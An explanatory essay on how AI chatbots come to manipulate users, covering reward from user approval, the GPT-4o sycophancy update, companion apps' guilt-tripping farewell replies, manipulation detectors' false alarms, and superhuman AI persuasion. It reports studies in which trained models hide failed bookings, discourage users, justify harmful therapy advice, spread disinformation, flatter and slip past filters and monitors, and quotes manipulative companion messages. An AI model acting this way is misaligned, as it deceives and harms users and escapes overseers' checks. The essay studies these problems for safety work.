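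Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let many of these messages through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding errors was deceptive. The chatbot still had an incentive to avoid admitting the failure, and the filter had blocked only the most obvious way of doing so.

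The judge did better at spotting harmful therapy and political conversations. But the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. When 2 per cent of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests contained no signs that a user was vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not fix the model's behaviour in therapy conversations, so the scores could give a developer false confidence. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, but normally only the developer has them.

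The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often endorsed deceiving people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning).

An auditor who judged intentions by this reasoning would usually conclude that the chatbot meant well. But the researchers had to use a very forceful prompt to get detailed explanations, and written reasoning may not show what produced the reply.

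### Sales, votes and likes

A company can create a similar incentive by training a model to win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winner. A second version of the training also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments.

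In the paper's main results, each gain came with an increase in bad behaviour, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The last column shows the share of messages with that behaviour before and after training.

| Task | Gain | Increase in bad behaviour | Share of messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70 → 6.97 |
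| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch beat the original's in about 56.3 per cent of comparisons. The two sales figures come from different versions of the training, and the election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, so neither of these pairs comes from a single trained model.

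The increase in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches out of 1,024, too few to rely on. The social media result is stronger, since Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, but the same training reduced Llama's false posts.

The pattern is more convincing than the headline numbers, because the measured misbehaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The pattern was less consistent when El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles. Populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

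Simulated audiences can predict some real preferences. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, people chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This doesn't show whether people preferred the deceptive descriptions or what customers would do after a purchase. One trained model, for example, invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, and a real buyer could discover the truth and leave a bad review.

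Both experiments therefore show that rewarding approval can be enough to produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real users, who differ from simulated ones in what they know and what they reward.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

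OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's "early assessment" of what caused the sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as those of Williams and colleagues. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called that decision wrong.

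This is good evidence that problems with approval ratings also occur outside simulations, but it isn't a controlled test of the incentive. OpenAI changed several things at once and fixed the problem by restoring the earlier model. To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would have had to train the update again without them and compare the two versions.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

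### Ratings after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea under controlled conditions in *RLHS*. They trained shopping chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One version learned from ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and another from ratings they gave after seeing the simulated outcome of their purchase.

The researchers scored each customer's result separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so paying £500 when a suitable £400 model was available scored 0.8.

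With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training but the average result fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When ratings came after the simulated purchase, the average result rose above zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained on later ratings told her that none did.

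The delay helps because the customer no longer has to predict whether the television will suit her, and the chatbot can't change the television's resolution by describing it more attractively. This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

This method and MONA are both meant to stop a model from earning reward by influencing how someone judges it, though they seem to conflict at first because MONA keeps later results out of the reward.

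Liang and colleagues also report that real participants got better results from the chatbot trained with delayed ratings and were more satisfied with it. Their method suits purchases because a customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. It would be less useful if a companion chatbot gradually changed what a user wanted, because she might approve of the change afterwards.

Another approach is to correct the reward model, the program that predicts people's ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to find and remove the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. The researchers then measured how often a reward model that had scored the right answer higher switched to favouring a wrong one because the user had suggested it.

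Across five reward models and four sets of questions, switching fell significantly in 12 of 20 comparisons. In the best case it fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But one model's rate on mathematics questions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. These tests cover only the reward models, and a chatbot trained on a corrected one might still learn other ways to score highly with it.

The most direct test would be to retrain a chatbot that has learned to manipulate real users, this time without the incentive, and measure how much manipulation remains. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

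### Imitation and instructions

Some manipulation would probably remain after the incentive changed, because models can also learn it by imitating human text. Carroll and colleagues point out that a developer who examined only the training objective would miss this, because it comes from the training data.

El and Zou's models produced populist rhetoric and disinformation even before training rewarded them for winning an audience. Populist rhetoric already appeared in 23 per cent of Llama's election statements and 27 per cent of Qwen's. Training raised these figures to at most 25 and 30 per cent, so about nine-tenths of the populism predated it. By contrast, Qwen's social media disinformation roughly tripled under the training that increased it most.

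Imitation may not explain all of the earlier behaviour, since the models' developers had already trained them to be useful assistants. Williams and colleagues found a high level of political sycophancy before their own training began. They say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the original training text.

If a habit comes from examples, the developer has to change the examples or how the model learns from them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tries the second option. During training, the developer adds an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, then leaves it out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to behave that way only when told to.

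In a test where users gave wrong answers to maths problems, instructions to praise the user reduced the praise in later replies, but the model still agreed with the wrong answers. A reviewer who counted compliments would have seen an improvement, even though the model was still misleading users.

A prompt can also give a model a manipulative goal that its training never rewarded. The travel assistants promoted sponsored flights because a system prompt encouraged them to, and Akbulut and colleagues used only instructions to make Gemini pursue a hidden goal. Better training might teach a model to refuse such instructions, but removing a reward for manipulation from training would not by itself stop a business from giving them.

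### Selection by retraining

A company can also reintroduce an incentive through its choice of which model to release. Suppose a developer never rewards its chatbot for high ratings, but trains ten slightly different versions, releases the one that users like best and builds the next ten from it. If flattery makes a version more popular, the chatbot will tend to become more flattering with each release.

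This can happen even if flattery has only a modest effect on popularity. Suppose flattery varies among the ten versions along a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.3 with how much users like them. The most popular of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in popularity, so its flattery is about 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. Over five releases, these small shifts add up to about 2.3 standard deviations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built the same kind of selection into their simulated recommender.

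Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A developer could remove an incentive by preventing the system from affecting people in a certain way, or hide it by training the system as if it had no such effect, which is how path-specific objectives work. A hidden incentive leaves the effect in place, and that effect can still make one version of the system more popular than another. A company that compares versions by ratings or hours of use may therefore select for manipulation that its training was designed to ignore.

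User ratings influenced both the training of OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the decision to release it, so removing them from the reward would still have left them influencing the release. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as deception even when user tests look good. This limits the selection pressure only if the company's other tests can detect the manipulation that users like.

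## Cases where the criteria disagree

A company that keeps whichever version of a product performs best can end up with a manipulative one that nobody planned. Some safeguards would notice this and others would not. The table applies four tests to that case and seven others:

- **Effects:** did the influence leave the person worse off, or lead her to a worse decision?
- **Incentives:** does influencing people this way raise the system's reward or its owner's profit?
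- **Intentions:** did the system act in order to change what she does by some means other than informing her?
- **Conduct:** did it break a rule against false statements, guilt trips, frightening people and hidden steering?

"Yes" means that the test raises an alarm.

| Case | Effects | Incentives | Intentions | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's assistant invents a shortage of seats to hurry a customer, who ignores it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
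| A recommender tries a post at random, and it radicalizes a user, who then watches more | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Automated testing picks a page that hides the cheapest option, though its designer only wanted a "good" page | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving | Slightly | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| A grocery app that earns the same on everything quietly lists healthier food first | No | No | Yes | Yes |
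| A coaching app, rewarded for each smoke-free day, frightens a user who asked it to press her hard | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An adviser without commission sincerely recommends a bad fund | Yes | No | No | No |
| An assistant's sound arguments persuade someone to take a job that she later regrets taking | Yes | No | No | No |

The four tests give conflicting results in each of these cases. The same tests flag both the coach and the airline's assistant, although the coach is doing what its user asked.

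### Results that nobody intended

Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of a designer who vaguely wants a good web page but can end up with one that exploits visitors, because exploitation increases sales. This can happen through A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares how well they work. Companies can automate the whole process, including the switch to the winning version.

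A test of the designer's intentions misses this, but an auditor could examine the testing software instead. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The testing software meets this definition, since it would have kept the other page if that one had sold more. But it would also meet the definition if both pages were honest, so the auditor would still have to say what is wrong with the page the software kept.

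If the auditor shows the designer the page, and the designer leaves it up after seeing that it hides the cheapest option, she is at least reckless. Judging designers by what they knew gives companies a reason not to check their pages, whereas an incentive test only requires showing that the page was chosen for its sales.

The recommender's random post is closer to a true accident. It would be natural to require repetition before calling a choice intentional. If the user watches the post to the end and the recommender shows her a similar one the next day because she did, the second choice is no longer random.

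Checking for repetition doesn't help if the first post is enough to radicalize someone. Suppose a recommender tries one random post a week on each of ten million users, and each post has a 1 in 100,000 chance of radicalizing the user who sees it. It would radicalize about 100 people a week without repeating itself to the same user. The developer can predict this even if the recommender can't, and can keep extremist posts out of the pool used for experiments.

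A simple conduct rule also misses the random post, because the recommender only showed a video that users are allowed to watch. Widening the rule to cover any post that might radicalize someone would catch this case, but it could also hide news reports and history lessons.

### Messages to users who say goodbye

Companion apps provide a real case with experimental evidence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 conversations from each of six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people classified the companion's reply.

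Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of 1,000 replies used a manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a mental health app called Flourish, had none in 200 replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Appeals to the companion's distress made up about a fifth of the manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics worked. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies (the neutral goodbye was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

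| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
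| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, but the guilt trip added only 26 seconds on average. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, so some of the extra messages were just second goodbyes. Anger and, for the last reply in the table, curiosity better explained why people stayed. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain it.

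These results are the basis for "slightly" in the table of cases. People stayed a little longer than they had meant to and didn't enjoy it any more, but nobody measured their welfare. They had also only just started using the chatbot, so we can't infer from the experiment how the same message affects someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year.

The incentive is easier to establish. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that an app that earns money from engagement has an incentive to delay the user when they say goodbye. Flourish's record is consistent with this, but one app is not enough to establish that the difference in incentives was the cause.

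Nobody outside the companies knows what they intended. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) that companies might be unaware of the specific messages, but that they often optimize their apps for engagement and so know in general that their models learn to keep people on the app. The study does not establish whether the tactics came from that optimization, developers' instructions or another part of training.

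A conduct rule easily covers the guilt trip, which counts as feigned distress on Washington's list for minors. The tactic that kept people longest, "I want to say one more thing," is the hardest for the list to cover. It shows no distress, so it would probably have to count as a statement "designed to" discourage breaks, and the reviewer would again have to prove a purpose.

Users may not make up for that gap. De Freitas says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. In the study itself, though, readers did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the tactic didn't make them want to quit, so a company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to remove it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity does less to keep people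 in the conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent. Teaching users to recognize the tactic might therefore help.

### Pressure and steering that people may want

The smoking coach is a typical false alarm for three tests. Its training rewards it for changing the user's behaviour, it intends to frighten her, and fear is on the list of banned means. The obvious refinement is an exception for consent. Carroll and colleagues regard influence as persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents. Under that exception, neither the coach nor a tutor whose student has asked to be taught would count as manipulative.

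But on Friday night the user writes, "Leave me alone, I'm having one." If she can withdraw her consent at any time, the coach has to stop just when she had wanted it to press her, but if she can't, it may go on frightening her because she ticked a box in March. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into not going back. He is supporting her own decision, but a way that wasn't manipulative would plausibly have been better. A coaching app could let the user choose in advance what kinds of pressure she wants and agree on a phrase that always stops the pressure.

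An exception for consent works less well for the companion app. Some users may want a companion that says it will miss them, but the company profits when they agree, so the exception gives it a reason to use the same tactics to get them to agree. The auditor would then have to check the consent screen for manipulation.

A grocery app that steers a shopper without her knowledge, and so without her consent, would pass a test of effects if she eats better as a result. Many philosophers would consider this a mistake, because few of them think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone.

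Defenders of such nudges point out that something has to come first in the list. The Encyclopedia replies that a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into somebody, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. So an influence can be unavoidable in general and still wrong when someone uses it deliberately. The example doesn't show that the nudge is wrong, because the bump made the rival late for his interview, while the nudge got the shopper to eat more vegetables.

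The app could tell shoppers how it orders the list and let them change it. The steering would then no longer be hidden, but if it also worked less well, some people would lose a health benefit. Cardiff University raises this kind of conflict, in which transparency about an influence can get in the way of preventing harm, as a practical objection to long lists of criteria.

### Bad advice and bad luck

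The case of the person who regrets her new job is a typical false alarm for a test of effects. The test can avoid it with a better baseline, one that judges her choice by what she could have known at the time. If the job was a good choice by that standard and the employer then unexpectedly went bankrupt, the auditor shouldn't count her regret against the assistant.

The same baseline doesn't clear the sincere adviser, because the fund's charges were too high from the start and anyone who checked them could have known that. The study of Canadian advisers' own portfolios suggests that this kind of bad advice may be common. An auditor looking for manipulation would be wrong to accuse the adviser of it, but a regulator who wants to protect savers would still want to find him, and could send him for training.

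An incentive test misses him because he gains nothing from the error, and it likewise misses a model that copied false urgency from old sales text.

Effect tests also miss attempts that fail, such as the invented shortage of seats. Testing across many customers fixes much of this problem. If the message hurries three customers in every hundred, an auditor who examines one customer will usually find no effect, but one who compares many thousands will probably find it. A tactic that never works would still go undetected, though it would do no damage until the assistant got better at it. A conduct rule catches such a tactic the first time the assistant tries it.

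### A thousand conversations in a million

Even a good test makes many mistakes when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are manipulative. A detector catches 95 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99 per cent of the honest ones (its specificity). It would flag 10,940 conversations, of which 9,990 would be honest.

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
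|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are correct, or about 9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of manipulative conversations, the share of correct alarms is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Catching the remaining 50 cases would barely change the result. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest conversation in a thousand.

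The assumed rate of 0.1 per cent is realistic. In Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude, the most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases, though some may not involve manipulation.

The assumed accuracy is high compared with published results. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) tested ways of finding malicious agents in social networks of AI agents. Its own method found about two-thirds of them, while a simpler baseline found half and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of the harmless agents. At those rates, the baseline would raise about 500 correct alarms and 55,000 false ones on the million conversations above. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that 82 per cent of GPT-4.1's alarms about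 one kind of hidden intention were correct when half the cases were real, but that share fell sharply when only 5 per cent were.

Running a second detector on the flagged conversations could help a lot. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the two detectors may well make mistakes on the same conversations. The scam detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations, and all four began with a wrong number.

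A detector's accuracy is also hard to measure. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot followed a schedule of manipulative and neutral turns. Human coders found the planned tactic in 88 per cent of the manipulative turns, and some manipulative tactic in 2 per cent of the neutral ones. If the coders were right, a perfect detector scored against the schedule would appear to have a specificity of only 98 per cent. Labels like these could not confirm the 99 per cent assumed above.

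### Blocking, training and fining

How much these errors matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant only has to rewrite its reply, stopping 950 manipulative conversations in a million is well worth about 11,000 rewrites. A false alarm does more harm if it leads the assistant to withhold an urgent medical warning, or the system to warn the user about manipulation. As the scam detector's developers note, a missed scam can do much more harm than a needless warning, but people stop trusting warnings that come too often.

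A developer who uses the detector as a training signal can largely ignore the 9 per cent figure. Training would push the model away from manipulation, however rare manipulation is, because it would penalize 95 per cent of manipulative replies and only 1 per cent of honest ones, and random errors mostly average out.

Systematic errors are much more dangerous in training. Suppose the detector catches every tactic except one-sided selections of true facts. If those still raise the model's reward, training will favour them, and the detector may miss almost all of the trained model's manipulation. The chatbot that stopped lying about failed bookings changed in a similar way when it began talking users out of booking. False alarms can also do damage. If the detector keeps flagging accurate but frightening health warnings, the model will learn not to give them.

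Fines require much stronger evidence about the individual case. A regulator who fined a company for each alarm would be wrong about ten times for every time she was right. She could instead use the alarms to choose which conversations to read, if the company had kept them. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who warns that companies that personalize their messages may generate too many versions to monitor or recover later.

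Alarms can also be evidence about a company as a whole. A company with a million honest conversations would expect 10,000 alarms, give or take about 100 by chance. A company where 1,000 of the million conversations were manipulative would expect 10,940, which is far outside that range. But this comparison only works if the false-alarm rate is known very precisely. If the honest company's rate were 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would expect 11,000 alarms and look worse than the manipulative one.

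### Combining the tests

A regulator could try to avoid these errors by combining all four tests. Suppose each had the accuracy assumed above and their mistakes were unrelated. If the regulator acted only when all four tests flagged a conversation, it would catch 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of manipulative conversations, with almost no false alarms. If it acted when at least one test did, it would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 39,000 honest conversations in a million.

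Requiring all four features looks excellent on those figures because the calculation assumes that every manipulative conversation has all four. The table of cases shows why that assumption is wrong. The all-four rule would not clearly catch any of the eight cases. It would exclude the airline's assistant because the customer ignored it, and the page because its designer meant well. It could catch the companion app only if someone established what the company or the system was aiming at.

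Flagging every case that raises at least one alarm would catch all eight, including the sound career advice. Requiring three alarms isn't much better, because it would catch the coach as well as the airline's assistant, the page and the companion app.

A more promising rule applies only when the conduct rule is breached and there is also a bad effect or a bad intention. It covers the airline's assistant, the page, the companion app, the grocery app and the coach, and an exception for requested pressure then excludes the coach. It doesn't cover the career advice, the sincere adviser or the random post. In the last two cases, training the adviser and removing extremist posts from the experiments would help more than accusing anyone of manipulation.

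Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has a similar structure but also requires significant harm, which would probably exclude most of these cases. That requirement makes sense for a prohibition with very large fines, but a developer deciding whether to rewrite a reply has no reason to wait for significant harm.

The combined rule misses any case that its conduct test misses, because it considers effects and intentions only after a breach of conduct. For example, if the developer's list doesn't cover a one-sided selection of real plane crashes, the rule can't catch it, whatever its effects or the intentions behind it.

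## Which target works for AI that persuades better than people

A list of banned tactics is most likely to have gaps when the persuader is more skilled than the people who wrote the list. AI systems may already be that skilled in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

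In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

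| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims but gained only about one point in persuasiveness, which could be due to chance. Even the best of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored 4 points below the AI.

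In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text in less time. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

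The experiments didn't test speech, face-to-face meetings or persuaders whom the listener already trusts, and the participants were paid volunteers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Superhuman but not irresistible

Persuasion is superhuman if it changes people's minds more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. It is irresistible if it works on almost anyone, for almost any claim. The experiments are evidence that AI persuasion is superhuman, at least in text, but not that it is irresistible. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. More than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the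 position.

If an AI's influence were irresistible, the only reliable safeguard would be to keep people away from it, because nobody who had talked to it could be trusted to judge it. People facing an AI that persuades better than people but can be resisted can still look things up, ask somebody else or wait a week before deciding.

### Judges who are persuaded too

To test for effects, evaluators have to measure how much an AI influenced people and then judge whether the change was good for them. The first step is easier when the AI is more persuasive, because larger effects are easier to detect. The second step requires someone who knows the truth and hasn't been persuaded otherwise by the AI.

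Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were poor at detecting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An expert auditor would do better on subjects she knows, but the AI may know more than she does, and reading the transcript exposes her to the same arguments.

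The best reply is to check facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, such as whether the boots leak. An auditor can get these facts from an independent source and set the date of the check in advance.

The timing of measurement matters because persuasion fades. Someone talked into voting for a candidate may later change her mind, but she has already cast her vote. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later, but people had already made the first donations. An auditor should therefore record decisions when people make them and check the consequences later. This works for choices about boots and pensions, but much less well for political opinions.

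### Side effects of a strong persuader

Removing incentives has a clear advantage here because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the tactics an AI uses, and more capable systems may discover tactics that people don't understand.

The approach still needs a correct causal diagram. Suppose a developer stops rewarding a shop's assistant for changing what customers believe about the boots. A more capable assistant might discover that it can sell more by making customers distrust independent reviews. If the developer's diagram omits that effect, training will still reward it.

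It also works only if side effects are unlikely to damage people's minds. Farquhar and colleagues thought political beliefs might be stable enough, partly because people hear from many sides.

A strong persuader could undermine that assumption without any incentive to do so. The unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If someone asks one such assistant most of her questions, the other influences on her may be weak by comparison, and a small slant in its answers could matter a lot. The developer would have to test for this with the kind of trial that people who target effects already want.

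### Aims that people cannot read

Tests of intention depend on people being able to understand a system's aims once they find them. Probes trained to detect one kind of lie already do poorly at detecting others, and a system that models its users in more detail than any psychologist could might aim to produce states of mind that people have no word for.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may not be enough. The highest of the three tiers of loss-of-control risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a model so stealthy that monitoring it and its reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

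Interpretability tools may improve along with the models, and AI systems may help build them. A stronger reply is that the behavioural test of intention doesn't require an auditor to read the system's aim from its internals. She only has to specify the outcome that worries her, such as a vote, without understanding the steps that lead to it. But a more capable system is more likely to recognize that it is being tested.

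### Persuading with ordinary facts

A list of banned tactics would have ruled out little of what the models said in many of these conversations. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, and the models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

A regulator could limit how much text an AI sends, since short, slow messages removed the AI's lead over people. But participants rated both the constrained models' arguments and their own learning almost 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. The same limit would make an assistant worse at explaining a mortgage, and would still leave it as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

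A general standard requiring accurate, relevant and balanced information applies even to tactics nobody has listed. A human reviewer couldn't check 37 claims during a 15-minute conversation, but an AI grader might be able to. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the persuaders' claims and check them against web searches.

The assistant must not persuade the grader either. A developer could show one grader a list of the assistant's claims, without the surrounding argument, and ask whether they are true. A second grader would have to read the whole conversation to judge what the assistant had left out, so it would be easier to mislead.

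### Does the method favour the truth?

Another test is whether a method of persuasion works better for true claims than for false ones. The idea goes back to Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, in ideal conditions, it helps people who are right more than people who are wrong. Violence and engaging documentaries are symmetric because they work as well for either side. A tobacco company, for example, can hire as good a film-maker as a health institute can.

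This test catches some manipulation that a fact-checker would miss. Descriptions of real plane crashes would put a traveller off a safe airline about as effectively as off a dangerous one, so they fail the test even though every statement is true. A comparison of accident rates would pass, because it would work much better against the dangerous airline than against the safe one.

Suppose an auditor tries an assistant's method on many claims whose truth she knows. It moves people 12 points towards true claims and 10 points towards false ones. If a share t of the claims that people hear is true, their average movement towards the truth is

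12t − 10(1 − t) = 22t − 10

This is positive when t is above about 45 per cent. A company that used the method mainly to promote false claims would still mislead people on average.

Even with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 2-point difference isn't quite enough to improve someone's accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 ends at 0.62 for a true claim, scoring 0.38² = 0.144, and at 0.60 for a false one, scoring 0.60² = 0.36. Her average is 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 she started with, because she is now about 61 per cent confident in claims that are true only half the time.

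Greater persuasive power makes this problem worse. If she starts at 0.5, becoming certain of a true claim improves her score by 0.25, while being moved to 0.71 on a false claim worsens it by slightly more. Once false claims move people by 21 points, persuading them of an equal number of true ones cannot make up for the loss. An auditor therefore has to look at the size of the effect on false claims as well as the difference.

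The persuasion experiments suggest that when only one side is talking, supplying many facts is not much more persuasive for true conclusions than for false ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. But this is a correlation, and there was no agreement on which policy positions were true, so a proper test would assign true and false conclusions at random.

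Alexander also doubted his idea. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), he asks whether rational debate might lead people away from the truth on some issues. If so, a method that passes on the auditor's test claims could still fail on the questions that matter most.

### Giving the persuader an opponent

A false claim may be easier to expose if someone is there to attack it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

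Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to questions about it, and judges who couldn't read the story then answered the questions. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Language model judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

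That last result is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill can favour the truth when an opponent is present. The debaters could, however, support their answers with verified quotations from the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the method to subjects such as mathematics and coding, using language models as judges. Debate beat advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

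A customer buying boots normally hears only from the shop. She could ask another company's assistant to argue against the purchase, but that would be tedious for boots, though worthwhile for a pension. If that assistant and the shop's had learned from similar data, they might also make the same mistakes.

### When everyone agrees with one system

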